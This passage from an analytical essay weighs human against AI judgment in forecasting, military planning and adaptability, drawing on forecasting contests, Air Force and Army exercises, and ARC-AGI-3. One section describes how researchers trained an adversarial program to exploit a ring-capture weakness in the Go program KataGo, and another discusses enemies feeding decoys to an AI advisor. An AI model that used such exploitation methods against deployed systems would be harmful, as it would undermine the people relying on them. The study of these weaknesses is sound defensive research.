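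Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms, one led by a person with AI engineers and advisors and the other staffed and led entirely by AI. They consider this a fairer comparison than a person alone against an AI, since people will have AI help too. The human leader's advisors simulate the effects of a decision and justify their suggestions in terms the leader can follow, for example by proposing to sell a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive could do better only through strategies that nobody can explain briefly. In chess, for example, a program's reason for sacrificing its queen may be an enormous tree of later moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would work in an unpredictable world, or that a board would follow one blindly.

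This is a test of added value as defined earlier, where T is the human-led firm's score and A is the other firm's. If the horizon argument is right, T and A will be nearly equal on long-range strategy. A human leader would then put the firm at little disadvantage, which is a weaker claim than that the leader contributes something.

### What leaders' test scores show

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite economists who matched scores on the cognitive test in the Swedish army's entrance examinations with the men's later occupations and earnings.

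| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

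Doctors and lawyers score higher on cognitive tests than most of the people who run companies and countries, although the leaders generally earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that quick processing of information is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, but they score much lower.

The table shows who gets selected to lead, not how well they lead. Voters and boards also choose people for ambition, charm, loyalty and connections. A parliament of people with doctors' scores might make better or worse decisions than the present one, and we can't tell which from these figures. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would already have hired cleverer ones if cleverer ones did better. That assumes boards can recognize good long-range decisions, but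 Barak and Edelman observe elsewhere in the same essay that people still argue, even with hindsight, over whether some famous executives succeeded. Their reply also doesn't cover parliaments, whose members aren't hired by companies.

The figures for chief executives are also evidence for the opposite. Their average score rises from 0.4 to 0.85 as the firm gets larger, and larger firms presumably require decisions that reach further and involve more people, though they may simply have more candidates to choose from. The whole table also covers a narrow range of ability. Even the cleverest Swedish conscript can't read every embassy cable of the past fifty years, so differences among conscripts are a poor guide to what a system that can read them all would achieve.

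Readers of Barak and Edelman raised two other objections. One pointed out that an AI system needs only one effective strategy that humans can't comprehend, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. Another disputed sorting jobs by time horizon, since the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many politicians plan only as far as the next election.

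Another difficulty is that an organization doesn't have to see six years ahead to do well over six years. It can act on a six-month forecast, watch what happens and forecast again. That gives it twelve rounds, and better short-range forecasts could put it ahead in each one. Barak and Edelman's human-led firm is partly safe from this objection because it also has short-range AI. It falls behind only if its leader uses the forecasts badly or too slowly.

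### A model of the shrinking gap

A small model makes it easier to see what a longer horizon does to an advantage. Suppose that the predictable share of an outcome, meaning the part that anyone could work out from present evidence, falls as $e^{-t/2}$, with *t* in years. The advisor captures 90% of the predictable share and the person captures 50%. The gap between them is then

$$(0.9 - 0.5)\,e^{-t/2}.$$

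| Horizon | Predictable share | Advisor | Person | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 1.8 |
| Two years | 0.368 | 0.331 | 0.184 | 0.147 | 1.8 |
| Six years | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 1.8 |

The gap between the advisor and the person shrinks from 0.31 at six months to 0.15 at two years and 0.02 at six years, but the advisor always captures 1.8 times as much as the person.

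The absolute gap matters for a single decision with given stakes. If complete knowledge of the outcome would be worth 100 to a government, and partial knowledge is worth a proportionate amount, the advisor's lead is worth 31 at six months and 2 at six years. The government could usually ignore a lead of 2, but the decisions with the longest horizons are often the biggest. If the six-year question is what kind of navy to build, and complete knowledge would be worth 5,000, the same gap is worth about 100.

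The ratio matters when someone can repeat a decision many times or when success depends on doing better than a rival. An investor whose gains are proportional to their foresight needs nine bets to earn what the advisor earns from five of the same size, whether the bets run for six months or six years. If two rivals split a prize in proportion to how much each foresees, the one with the advisor's foresight gets 64% of it at every horizon.

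The same difference can also be measured in time. In this model, the advisor forecasts any event as well as the person could about fourteen months later. Human forecasters differ in a similar way. According to the Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the best performers in large forecasting studies, could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

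The numbers in the model are invented, and the constant ratio is an assumption. Barak and Edelman's own picture is more favourable to people. If a rule of thumb captures whatever remains predictable at long range, the person can use the rule too, and the ratio falls to 1. The ratio could also rise, if the few remaining clues are buried in so much material that only a machine finds them. Finding out which happens would require scoring forecasts over many years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting over such periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

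### Thirty ventures, before anyone knew the result

The evidence is much better over shorter periods. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for new products in advance. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. All the forecasters made their predictions within three days in autumn 2025, and Csaszar and colleagues publicly archived them before the results came in. The models could not have read the answers beforehand, as they often can in such tests.

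GPT-5 first condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the amount raised so far. Each competing model then compared every pair of the 30 projects, explaining its reasoning before predicting which would raise more. It compared each of the 435 pairs in both orders, in case the order influenced its choice, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank.

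The 346 managers recruited online each judged three of the same pairs, and Csaszar and colleagues pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as banking and venture capital ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without digital help.

The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and around 0 if it is no better than random. The table also gives the percentage of pairs of projects in the right order, and the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects as a percentage of what the true top five raised.

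| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini was not the only system to do well. Claude models, which do well on most standard tests, ranked near the bottom of the AI models. Of three such tests that Csaszar and colleagues checked, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, was clearly associated with better foresight. A government would therefore be unwise to choose an advisor based on its general reputation.

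The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less secure, narrowly missing the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.063). There were only 30 projects and three investors, and the best model was picked from a much larger field, so its score is more likely to have been raised by luck. The investors also had a harder task. Csaszar and colleagues had the models compare projects in pairs, because ranking them all at once is prone to error, but asked the investors to rank them all at once. When they repeated the exercise with 26 other projects and no human participants, GPT-5 models and Gemini again did well, though with lower scores.

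The projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926, so finding the few big successes was worth far more than ranking the failures correctly. The managers' pooled ranking looked almost random overall, but its top five captured 85% of the available money (last column of the table), far more than the best investor's top five. An intelligence chief looking for one serious threat among thirty reports has a similar problem, and would care more about this measure than about rank correlation.

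When Csaszar and colleagues merged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the result scored 0.67, better than the investor but worse than Gemini, which is another case of augmentation without synergy. Merging Gemini's ranking with the second-best model's produced 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human check at the end of a process adds errors to a stronger machine's work. But the experiment only merged finished rankings. The investor never saw Gemini's reasons or had to choose when to override it, so the result doesn't rule out gains from real collaboration.

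### From crowdfunding to geopolitics

The tournament doesn't refute Barak and Edelman. A Kickstarter campaign lasts a few weeks, and the horizon argument implies a large machine advantage over that period. The fundraising results don't show how people and machines compare at predicting several years ahead.

Unlike the backers of a Kickstarter project, a government that plans an attack tries to fool forecasters. It hides its preparations, stages false ones and may change its plans if it learns that others expect them. The forecaster's own government is also a player in the crisis, and its response can make a correct warning look wrong. Csaszar and colleagues list competitors' reactions and longer horizons among the things their Kickstarter test leaves out.

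The models could also draw on a great deal of writing about how products sell, whereas there have been very few crises between nuclear powers. Every forecaster in the tournament received the same prepared summary, which made the comparison fair but removed one way a person might add value. A foreign minister may have spent twenty hours in talks with the neighbour's president and noticed things that no report contains. Whether such impressions improve forecasts is an open question, and this experiment excluded them by design.

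### AI against the best human forecasters

The questions in forecasting contests are closer to the ones governments ask. The contests usually score probabilities. One measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

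ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some questions come automatically from databases of records such as conflict events, economic statistics and share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the difference at 0.017 and projected that it would disappear around November 2026. In a February 2026 survey of superforecasters, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was that AI would win by 2028.

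The announcement came sooner, in July 2026, with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a process for finding and filtering current information. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the best systems and the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind). This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, though any difference for Cassi's system is probably small.

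The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaints are specific. The 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals. Many of the questions, such as a market question about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are also unlike those Good Judgment's clients bring.

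Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on the results of 527 forecasters up to August. After he corrected for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the claim that the market questions reveal independent machine judgment, but the superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either.

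Early announcements can also be wrong. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's provisional table in March 2026, but only one did a month later.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season and can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the AI systems can't see. Metaculus takes the median forecast of the professionals on yes-or-no questions and compares it with the median of the ten best bots, chosen on other questions. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

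$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right).$$

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported an average of −1.25 by spring 2026. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer season, a difference of about 0.3%, with a p-value of 0.935. The professionals were nominally ahead, but the result gives no reason to think they forecast better. In July, Good Judgment had supported its own position by citing the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since disappeared.

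Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer season, but only six placed in the top ten, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, as a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.

In September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The cup rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favors a program that constantly checks the news. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

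All these contests include geopolitical questions, but the headline scores combine them with questions about car deliveries, petrol prices and sport, so they can't show how well AI predicts wars and treaties alone. De Neufville (2026) gives an informed opinion in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In 2025 he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close. He isn't neutral, because he works with an AI forecasting company, but he did revise his view publicly.

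On questions that are already defined and will be settled within a few months, the best human teams no longer have a demonstrable edge on their own. A forecast from superforecasters can also cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an automated one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry that could once afford twenty good forecasts a year can now buy thousands, and its rivals can do the same.

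### Forecasting what a decision would change

Leaders usually want conditional forecasts, such as how likely an attack would be if they sent troops and how likely if they didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A proper measurement was some months away.

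An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a decision-maker. Suppose that in tense winters the chance of attack is 60% without reinforcements and 45% with them, and that in calm winters it is 10% without and 5% with. Troops reduce the danger in both cases, but governments mostly send them in tense winters. If 80% of winters with reinforcements were tense, compared with 20% of winters without them, then attacks occurred in 37% of winters with reinforcements and 20% of winters without. An advisor that had learned only this pattern would correctly forecast more attacks in winters when troops were sent. A leader who treated that forecast as advice would keep the troops at home and make an attack more likely.

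To avoid mistaking correlation for cause, a forecaster has to ask why earlier governments sent troops. People who know the history may be able to answer that, but they often make the same mistake. The best people probably still lead in this part of forecasting for now, and a leader should ask an automated advisor to explain what the decision itself would change.

### Possibilities nobody has asked about

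Contest organizers write the questions, so entrants get no credit for seeing that a question needed to be asked. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, whose work Csaszar and colleagues contrast with their own, think human strategists have their real advantage in seeing this. In their view, original strategies come from new theories about how the world works, and a system trained on existing text can recombine old ideas but can't supply the theory needed to tell which facts matter. The venture tournament doesn't test this claim, because its projects and question were fixed in advance.

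Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the AI company Mantic, claims that the most advanced AI systems now formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Shevlane has a product to sell, but Good Judgment, which has an interest in defending human forecasters, also uses AI to help generate questions.

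A language model can quickly list a thousand things that might go wrong, so the valuable skill is picking the few that deserve a busy leader's attention. Evaluators could test this skill by giving experienced officials and an advisor the same reports and asking each for twenty developments in the coming year that would force a change of policy. A year later, people who hadn't seen the lists would name the events that did force one, and the evaluators would check which lists contained them. The limit of twenty is essential because longer lists would otherwise have an advantage. One year in one country would yield only a handful of such events, so the test would need to cover many countries or many years.

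Even if the advisor predicted better than people, a person could still help by thinking of something it missed. Two governments that buy the same advisor and give it similar reports will receive much the same warnings. An official who adds an attack on undersea cables to one government's list gives that government time to prepare for a threat its rival isn't watching for.

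## Adaptability: responding when the situation is new

No list of warnings is complete, so every government eventually faces a situation that neither its staff nor its advisor foresaw. To adapt, the government needs somebody to notice that events no longer fit the old picture and somebody to form a new one, and it has to change its plan while a change can still help.

Speed at one of these steps may not make up for slowness at another. Suppose a country has put its reserves in the north, where it expects its neighbour to attack, but the attack will come in the south in ten days. The staff needs six days to notice that the neighbour's supply trains are heading the wrong way, three to work out what this means and three to draft new orders, so the orders are ready after twelve days, two days too late. An advisor that drafts orders in a minute cuts the total to about nine days, which is soon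 enough if we ignore the time troops need to travel. But if the advisor's confident forecasts of a northern attack delay the staff's first suspicions by two days, the total rises to about eleven, and the orders are late despite the quick drafting.

### Boyd's cycle and the case for human orientation

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described adapting under pressure as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The person then observes the results of the action, and the cycle starts again. Many soldiers and managers take this to mean that whoever completes the cycle faster wins.

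Boyd cared more about orientation, the impressions of the world that a person uses to make sense of information. He thought these impressions come from heritage, culture, experience and current events, and that they influence what a person looks for, decides and does. Two officers may therefore differ in how they interpret the same observation, such as a satellite photograph of trains heading south. One who expects an attack in the north may dismiss it as routine traffic, while one who once saw the same army move tanks along that line may raise the alarm.

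*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) uses this idea to argue for human command. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, it argues that machine predictions will get worse where data are scarce or an enemy has tampered with them. In war, the opponent also reacts, and small events can have enormous consequences. The article acknowledges that people's decisions are far from perfect in such conditions, but argues that emotion, culture and experience give them "a sporting chance" of judging clearly.

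Boyd's account explains human mistakes just as well. Experience made the staff in the example watch the north. A person's orientation can be wrong and slow to change, and nothing in the cycle guarantees that a general will revise it sooner than a machine would. Some scholars also criticize the cycle as too vague to test, and its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. An analogy can suggest where to look for a human advantage, but finding out whether one exists takes an experiment. The article appeared in July 2022, so its claims about what machines cannot do need checking against much newer systems.

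### Acting on a theory before the data support it

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a debate at a 2025 conference. In one, Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because it learns which things have occurred together in the past, whereas a strategist reasons about what would cause something that hasn't happened yet.

A diplomat might believe that a neighbouring country's generals fear bankruptcy more than encirclement. No past crisis supports this, because nobody has ever offered them money. The diplomat can still use the belief to decide what to try (a trade deal) and which facts to look up (the army's debts). The generals' response will be the first real evidence. Felin would not expect a system trained on past crises to look into the debts.

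Felin asks readers to imagine a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was on trial. It would label the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun a delusion, since most of its texts did. That is probably right, but most scholars who had read the same books also rejected the idea. Galileo had also made observations through a telescope, which the model could not do, so its failure might come from a lack of observations rather than an inability to theorize.

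Felin's more useful evidence is a 2025 study in which Bonelli examined venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They became better at picking companies that resembled earlier successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally became enormous. A government whose advisor has learned from past crises might likewise handle familiar crises better but miss an unusual one. However, the investors used predictive software and still made the decisions themselves, so the study doesn't show what a modern AI system would choose on its own.

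Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter forecasting tournament, replies that people, too, can learn only from past experience. A machine can make up for weak judgment by examining vast numbers of possibilities, as chess programs do with only a rough sense of which positions are good. Several copies of a model can also debate a plan, with one proposing it, another attacking it and a third playing the competitor. But to improve, such a system needs feedback on whether its choices were good, and in strategy, unlike in chess, that often never becomes clear. Csaszar therefore thinks AI can do strategy if people make the results verifiable, for instance by running forecasting tests and having experts compare machine-written plans with human-written ones.

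Software can easily check whether a plan has enough fuel, and a wargame can give a rough idea of whether the plan would work against a particular enemy. In a crisis unlike any before it, there is much less to check a plan against. Csaszar would keep people overseeing decisions when the stakes are high and feedback is weak, so for now he and Felin would both leave a person responsible for the diplomat's problem.

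But weak feedback also makes people worse. Lakhani, another contributor, points out that executives rarely reason like ideal causal theorists, and that a fair test would compare AI with real, fallible experts. Felin has shown that people can act ahead of the evidence, but not that they do it well. People remember the leaders whose unsupported theories turned out to be right. To find out whether people have an edge here, researchers would have to record many such theories in advance, from both officials and advisors, and count the failures as well.

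### The DASH-3 planning experiment

Military planning is partly verifiable, and in September 2025 the US Air Force compared people with machines at one part of it. This was the Nellis trial already mentioned, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH-3). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that six industry teams and one from the Air Force's Shadow Operations Center brought planning software to an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. American, Canadian and British military personnel took part.

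Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes an experiment with problems that ranged from routine to odd. Participants had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. For each problem, people and software proposed courses of action, and the Air Force judged whether these were viable and tactically valid.

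| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | about 19 minutes | under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Accounts of the speed differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, said that AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute and that they were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. A 90% reduction from 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute requires a reduction of about 95%. One figure may be rounded, or the two may come from different comparisons. War on the Rocks credited a single system with both the sub-minute time and the 97% rating, but Henley gives no separate time for the tool that earned that rating. The gain in the title of Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’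 in Air Force experiment* is from the first DASH experiment. The Air Force's account supports the conclusion that AI tools could produce options in under a minute where people typically took about 19, and that the best tool's options were twice as likely to be sound.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The best tool's vendor had cleaned its data, including every spreadsheet and all the written material. The organizers deliberately put people under stress, gave them an hour and chose problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The 48% therefore comes from stressed people working outside their specialty, and an experienced joint planning staff might have done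 much better.

Unfamiliar problems are well suited to testing adaptability. Both sides received about 20 pages of new material beforehand, from the commander's intent to the performance of missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, but the best tools didn't. This gives machines a real advantage in new situations, although a well-organized reference sheet might help a staff reduce it.

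DASH-3 tested mainly the last part of adapting. The organizers told everyone what the problem was, so nobody had to notice that their understanding of the situation was out of date. People had also organized the information about the new situation before it was given to the best tool, and in a real surprise there may be no time for that. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" that gave people something to build on.

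The ratings also depend on the judges. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on 378 player actions in nine crisis games, with the same dice rolls both times. When a judge could set the difficulty freely, 14 to 16% of the outcomes changed. When it started from a number in a rulebook, 3 to 6% changed. Epstein studied AI judges in a different kind of game, so those rates don't carry over to DASH-3. Inconsistency of that size would not easily explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a consistent preference for the way software writes plans could explain some of it. Henley doesn't describe how the Air Force judged the options or how many there were.

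### Two Army exercises

An advisor that drafts plans quickly can still slow a staff down if people become attached to a bad draft. Wilcox, who had joined Barry in recommending automated advisors in 2024, later saw this happen and described it with Metcalf in *AI Command and Staff* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

On 18 July 2025, officers on a US Army War College course played a game about the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. Instructors discouraged the team from using it at first, and when they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players realized this about thirty minutes into the game, but one still defended the plan because the machine had approved it. Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost because it was slow to change course.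 They attribute the delay to anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits later thinking, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

Someone on the team found the flaw, but the software had helped create it. Scoring the team's plan only after the correction would give the team credit for the fix without counting the half hour they lost.

In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, student Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem without precedent.

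This conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise showed. Taiwan was a familiar subject, and GPT-4o's training data must have contained a great deal about it, yet neither GPT-4o nor a room full of people identified it as relevant. The facilitator did, after watching earlier classes whose proposals had covered Taiwan when it was more in the news. That suggests experienced people have an advantage over both novices and this particular model. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an old model by the time they published.

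### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well newer systems learn something unfamiliar. It is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and then win. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

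As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many actions the system needs. If *h* is the number of actions a fairly efficient person takes on a level, and *a* is the number the system takes, the score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Harder levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved 60% of the games.

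The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two finished, so a typical person may well fail some.

Machines did extremely badly at first. The best score at the March 2026 launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Scores rose so much within six months that the March results can't be cited as proof of a lasting human advantage.

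Reports of Astra's launch often gave a much higher figure, 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes both scores, which differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The 62.7% is therefore the figure to compare with other companies' models, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

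Memory also made a large difference to the older model. Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI tested it with similar features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A defence ministry that connects a strong model to software that discards its working notes could end up with a much less adaptable advisor than the test results suggest.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand it devised and planned from them. This poses a problem for Felin's argument, because the scored games are private and Astra had to discover how they worked by trying things. That is at least a simple version of forming a causal theory and testing it. However, each game was a small world whose designers had made sure there was something to find, and Felin's strategists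 have no such assurance.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice at this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well with common game mechanics but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Preparation can also produce misleading scores. In an experiment before ARC-AGI-3 launched, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built by hand, but 0% on another with the same harness.

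ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The more careful September analysis acknowledges that the games are closed, follow fixed rules and lack the complexity of the real world. Two other differences matter to a strategist. A player starts with no picture of the game and so has little to unlearn, whereas a staff that has watched the north for years has to give up a belief. The game also stays still while the player thinks, and may offer an undo key, and no opponent is studying the player and changing the game in response.

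### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

By 2022 KataGo, a freely available program, played the board game Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. Over more than a million games against KataGo, the second program found a weakness. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring while playing elsewhere to draw KataGo's moves away. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. The attacking program won nearly all its games this way, although it wasn't good at Go in general.

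Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, learned to use the trick himself. In early 2023 he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested three such defences: training on hand-built examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Training on known examples had not taught the programs to counter the trap in general.

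These results concern Go programs from several years ago, and an advisor based on a language model will have different weaknesses. But the results show that a machine can be better than everyone under ordinary conditions and still make mistakes that a competent amateur would see coming. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a machine will perform when somebody looks for the situations it handles worst.

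### Whether an enemy preserves a human role

An enemy can deliberately create situations that the advisor handles badly, for example by feeding it decoy formations and false signals, as War on the Rocks warns. But this does not guarantee that people will always be necessary. In the Go case, a program found the weakness and won by exploiting it before Pelrine learned the method and used it himself. In a contest between states, the search for weaknesses in an enemy's advisor could also become mostly automated.

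People have a better claim to a role in defence. Someone watching KataGo's game could have seen the ring closing and stepped in. This works when people and machines fall for different tricks, and when the person doesn't raise too many false alarms. Suppose an enemy sets traps in a share *e* of decisions, and the advisor falls for every trap but is otherwise always right. An officer catches 60% of the traps and wrongly overrides 4% of the sound recommendations. The officer improves the results when

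$$0.6\,e > 0.04\,(1 - e),$$

which means when more than one decision in 16 is a trap. If falling for a trap does ten times as much damage as wrongly overriding good advice, the officer is worth having when there is just one trap in about 150 decisions. An enemy would presumably save its traps for decisions where the damage is greatest, which favours keeping the officer. But the enemy can study the officer too, and armies were deceiving one another's generals long before there was any software to deceive.

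How often traps occur depends partly on an enemy's access to the advisor. The program that beat KataGo needed a copy of it to practise against. A secret advisor may be hard to copy, but many governments are buying versions of commercial models that anyone can query. Weaknesses in the public version might carry over to the military one, just as the ring trick carried over between Go programs.

The defenders have even better access, and can run their own attacking program against the advisor before an enemy does. They could then mix the traps the program finds into ordinary cases, give officers the cases with the advisor's recommendations, and count how many traps the officers catch and how much good advice they reject. The measured rates would replace the invented 60% and 4%. If officers caught few of the traps, or a second program caught more with fewer false alarms, the enemy's cunning would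 be a poor reason to keep people at this task.

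## Resilience: deciding when the advisor fails

An officer who rejects a bad recommendation still has to make a decision, but now without the advisor. Officers also have to do this when an enemy cuts a cable or a government bans a supplier. Resilience is the ability to keep making acceptable decisions at such times and to recover afterwards. It requires less of people than the other proposed advantages because they don't have to outperform the advisor. A staff that gets 70 of 100 decisions right may add nothing while an advisor that gets 90 right is working, but it is very valuable when the advisor stops working.

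### Resilience and related ideas

Engineers use the word "resilience" in several ways. Woods (2015), a specialist in how complex systems cope with surprise, found that some people mean recovery from a shock, some mean robustness, and others mean the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds what a system can normally handle.

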